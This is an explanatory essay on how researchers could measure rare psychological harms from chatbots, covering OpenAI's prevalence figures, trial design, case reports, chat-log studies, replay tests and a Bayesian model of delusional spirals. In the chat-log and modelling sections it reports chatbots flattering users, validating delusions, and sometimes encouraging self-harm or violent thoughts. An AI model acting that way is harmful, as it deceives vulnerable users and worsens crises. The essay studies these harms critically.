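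OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If these shares still held with 1.2 billion users, there would be 840,000 people in the first group and 1.8 million in each of the other two, with some overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describe new safeguards and tests but contain no newer estimates.

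Such rare signs are hard to count. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. If 2 in 10,000 users are in crisis, a system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5 in 10,000 of the rest would flag about 6.8 in 10,000 users (1.8 correctly and 5 wrongly). That is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but almost three quarters of the flagged users would not be in crisis.

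A company could easily run a live test on 470,000 people, but false alarms would weaken that test too. If a new version doubled real crises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 users, the hypothetical system would flag 6.8 users in 10,000 instead of 5.9. Detecting that difference would take about 1.2 million people per arm.

Even accurate rates would not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. If 25 in 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year, roughly the rate in epidemiological surveys, then about 300,000 of ChatGPT's users will have one this year even if ChatGPT is harmless. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis and nobody is awake to help. If the chatbot makes one person's crisis worse and persuades another to ring a helpline, both cases count equally in OpenAI's figures.

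Weekly shares also count people who were already ill, whereas a trial would count new cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) found that symptoms had lasted a median of four months, or about 17 weeks, in reports of harm linked to chatbots. If that is typical and people show signs every week while ill, about 0.004% of users (0.07% ÷ 17) become ill each week, or between 1 and 2 in 10,000 over four weeks. This very rough calculation suggests that the rates in the sample-size example are about the right size.

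### Dependence scores as a stand-in for a crisis

Researchers can avoid an enormous trial by using a surrogate endpoint. An emotional dependence score is an obvious candidate because every participant has one. But the score is a good surrogate only if a chatbot that raises it also causes more crises.

A treatment can improve a surrogate without reducing the harm it stands for. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, patients given either of two such drugs died more often than patients given a placebo. Similarly, a duller chatbot might lower the average dependence score while still confirming the delusions of the few people who kept using it.

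The dependence score has to be validated across many randomized comparisons. Checking that people with high scores have more crises later isn't enough, because the heartbeats would have passed that check. Validation requires counting crises, and so needs the huge samples that the surrogate was meant to avoid. A company could do this by surveying a few thousand users in each arm of, say, 30 live tests while counting crises among everyone in those arms. Later trials could then be small, at least for chatbots similar to those tested.

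Dependence may not be the best surrogate. Morrin and colleagues' raters found compulsive chatbot use in 13.0% of the reports of harm and intensive use in 22.7%, but delusional beliefs in 55.1%. People may not have mentioned how much they used the chatbot. Still, a trial could also measure how firmly people hold unusual beliefs.

Researchers could begin by checking whether questionnaire scores match what people write to a chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analyses 155 transcripts from 130 Replika and Character.AI users who had also answered a survey about their attachment. Fewer than half of the 303 people surveyed shared transcripts, and those with the most troubling conversations may have been the least willing to share them.

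### Averages that hide harm to a few

Harm to a small group barely changes an average. If a chatbot made 2% of its users one point lonelier on the four-point scale and didn't affect the rest, average loneliness would rise by 0.02 points. The OpenAI and MIT trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 points or more. Benefits can also cancel harms in the average, as when a chatbot makes one user in ten half a point lonelier and another one in ten half a point less lonely.

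The same problem affects figures on chatbot use. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix News). Fewer than 2% had used it for more than three hours at a stretch, but 2% of a million teenagers is 20,000.

Researchers can look for hidden harm by comparing the spread of scores as well as the averages. In the example where harm and benefit cancel, the standard deviation would rise from about 0.80 to 0.83 if the effects were unrelated to how lonely people were beforehand. A trial would need about 5,500 people per arm to detect this increase reliably, and researchers still couldn't tell from it who had been harmed.

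It is tempting to search for the harmed group afterwards by analysing women, people under 30, people who live alone and so on. If the chatbot harms nobody and an analyst tests 20 independent groups at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The analyst can probably also think of a reason why that group is vulnerable. Such a finding needs confirmation in a new trial. It is safer to name one or two groups in advance and test whether the effect differs between them and everyone else, although this takes many more participants than testing the overall effect.

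Choosing the right group is difficult. Trials often exclude people with a history of psychosis, who seem an obvious choice, for ethical reasons. Only 5.9% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, so most people who are harmed may not belong to any group that researchers would have thought to study.

### Harms that build up over years

A harm that is too small to detect after a month could be large after several years. If a chatbot raised loneliness by 0.01 points a month, a four-week trial would almost certainly miss it. After three years the rise would be 0.36 points, nearly half a standard deviation. Effects don't always accumulate like this, but a short trial can't show whether they will.

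In the reports that said how long people had used chatbots, the median was 12 months. Morrin and colleagues suggest that risk may emerge through sustained use. The median is hard to interpret without knowing how long unharmed users had been using chatbots, because by late 2025 many ordinary ChatGPT users had also started at least a year earlier.

A three-year trial would have practical problems. If 5% of participants dropped out each month, only 16% would remain at the end. The company would also replace the model several times. Researchers would therefore do better to assign participants to a policy, such as "always use the least flattering setting", rather than to a particular model, and measure the policy's effect across successive models. Participants could still use other chatbots at work or on a friend's phone, which would make the arms more alike.

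### Effects on partners and communities

Trials usually survey only the person who uses the chatbot. Suppose a man confides in a chatbot every evening and feels 0.1 points less lonely, while his wife, whom he used to talk to, feels 0.3 points lonelier. If most couples in the trial were like them, the trial would show a benefit. Of the 185 reports in Morrin and colleagues' study, 90 came from someone other than the user, including 27 from partners, and a third of all the reports described a relationship breaking down. Surveying partners too would be fairly cheap.

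Interference, in which one participant's assignment affects another's outcome, is likely in a school, where a student with a companion chatbot may have less time for a classmate in the other arm. Researchers can deal with this by assigning whole schools instead of individual students, but they then need more people, because students at the same school tend to resemble each other. The number of participants grows by a factor of

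1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of students per school and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 200 students per school and r = 0.02, the factor is about 5. A trial that would have needed 390 students per arm now needs about 1,950, or ten schools.

Changes in what a whole community expects are harder still to study. Constant agreement from chatbots might lead people to regard an honest friend as rude. A trial with a few hundred people in a city won't change the city's manners. And if everyone there already uses a flattering chatbot, both arms experience the same change in manners, so comparing them won't reveal it. Researchers would have to assign different chatbots to whole towns, or compare countries that adopted chatbots at different times, which has the weaknesses of any natural experiment.

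### Reports from users, families and doctors

Reports of individual cases are often the first sign of a rare harm. Morrin and colleagues studied reports submitted through a website run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Common outcomes included isolation (56.8%) and job loss (16.8%), and four of the reports described a death by suicide. Of the 102 reports involving delusions, 50 described a chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The researchers call their results preliminary signal detection, not evidence of how common these harms are or what causes them.

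They also found that most of the harm began between April and September 2025, and noted that OpenAI released a sycophantic update in April. But the number of users was growing, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory across conversations the same month, and it withdrew the sycophantic update within days. The website also began collecting reports in August 2025, and people were most likely to report something recent.

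Doctors' notes avoid some of the problems of self-selection. Olsen and colleagues reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them (cited in Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). But psychiatrists see only people who seek or are brought to treatment, and they may not ask about chatbots.

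### The chat logs of 19 users with delusions

Moore and colleagues studied the conversations themselves. They obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. They defined 28 codes for things that users or chatbots do, such as expressing romantic interest, and used a language model to apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's coding matched the majority judgment of human raters 77.9% of the time.

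The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, but the researchers count summarizing what the user has just said as sycophancy, and chatbots do that with almost everyone. More strikingly, 37.5% of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often the chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts, 33.3% and 17%.

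After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. A user who is already absorbed will both say more affectionate things and keep chatting, so this does not show that romance prolongs conversations. Moore told the news site Futurism that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*). The logs can't support a much stronger claim, because all 19 users had delusions and there was no comparison group.

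A case-control study would add the missing comparison. Epidemiologists use this design for rare diseases because it starts from people who are already ill and so needs no enormous sample. Researchers could compare the logs of 200 harmed users with those of 200 similar users who came to no harm. If the chatbot had claimed to be conscious in 60% of the first group's logs and 30% of the second's, the odds ratio would be

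(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 3.5

For a rare harm, this would mean that users whose chatbots made such claims were about 3.5 times as likely to be harmed as other users. It would not prove that the claims caused the harm, because someone who is becoming delusional may be more likely to keep asking whether the chatbot is conscious.

### Tests with replayed and simulated users

Assigning a chatbot to someone in a delusional crisis to see what happens would be wrong, but researchers can safely test how a chatbot would reply to such a person. In *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 harmed users and had newer models reply at each point where the original chatbot had replied. Another language model scored the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

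Delusion-related behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its rate was 50.3%. They had chosen these conversations because they had gone badly, so a second attempt was likely to go better even if the model hadn't improved. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4's 15.6% with 50.3%, which still shows a large improvement.

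Longer message histories made some behaviours worse, which a test with single messages would miss. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when they also received the 350 preceding messages.

In these replays, the users' messages were written in reply to the original chatbot. If a newer model had questioned a delusion at the start, the user might have calmed down or gone to another chatbot, and a replay can't show which. Simulated users, usually played by another language model, can respond to the chatbot being tested, and OpenAI uses simulated conversations in its safety tests. But nobody knows how closely a simulated user resembles a person losing touch with reality.

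People can also pose as users. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, but the testers said some had been linked for long enough. Testers can find a broken safeguard this way, but they can't measure how many teenagers come to harm because of it.

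### A model in which sycophancy misleads an ideal reasoner

Mathematical models can show whether a suspected cause could produce a harm at all. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and she begins undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

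1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, like a news story about a rare allergic reaction.
3. The chatbot tells her one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
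4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each fact multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral, she has to hear 12 more facts against vaccines than for them. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

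Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals became more common as sycophancy increased. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiralled. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one.

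Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, and the model's own numbers explain why. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her truthfully unless both of its facts favour vaccines, so it succeeds 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. When she says they are safe, she hears a fact against vaccines only if both facts point that way, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. If she is confident enough in the false view to state it with probability q, the chance that the next fact supports it is

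0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This exceeds one half once q is above about 0.71. Beyond that point, a chatbot that is always sycophantic but never lies will on average push her further from the truth. Three misleading facts in a row at the start are enough to bring her to that point.

The main assumption is in the fourth step, where the user trusts the chatbot to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. She spiralled much less often than the trusting user, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, she noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot. Sycophancy was harder to notice when the chatbot was also unable to lie.

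Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised if ordinary people are too. This is fair for someone whose only source of information is the chatbot, but most people also have doctors, newspapers and friends. With their help, a mediocre reasoner may be safer than the ideal one in the model. The model's spiral rates also depend on numbers the researchers chose, and don't estimate how many real users spiral.

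### Combining these kinds of evidence with trials

Researchers can use the chat logs to choose which behaviours to test. A trial could randomly assign healthy adults to a chatbot that tells them their ideas are hugely important or to one that doesn't, and measure how sure they become of a harmless belief, such as that their recipe is original. Researchers could also run both versions through the replayed conversations. If the version that made healthy people overconfident also endorsed more delusions, that would be a good reason not to release it, even though nobody had yet shown that it causes psychosis.

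The link between overconfidence and a crisis would remain uncertain. Companies could help test it by releasing new versions to randomly chosen users first and recording reported crises by version, with clinicians checking the reports. This would turn case reports, which normally have no comparison group, into outcomes of a randomized trial.

Testing a protection among heavy users would need far fewer people, if crises are more common among them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one idea from the OpenAI and MIT trial was to prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. They add that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that the idea lapsed until reports of severe effects emerged months later. A small trial could hardly have detected a rare harm, so it is a poor reason to dismiss one.

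OpenAI now shows such reminders, and says that nearly half of the teenagers who received one paused or stopped within five minutes, according to 凤凰网. Some would have stopped anyway, and OpenAI could have found out how many by first giving the reminders to a random half of heavy users. If 2 in 1,000 of these users would otherwise have had a crisis during the test, and the reminders halved that rate, about 23,500 people per arm would have been enough for the same trial to detect the reduction.
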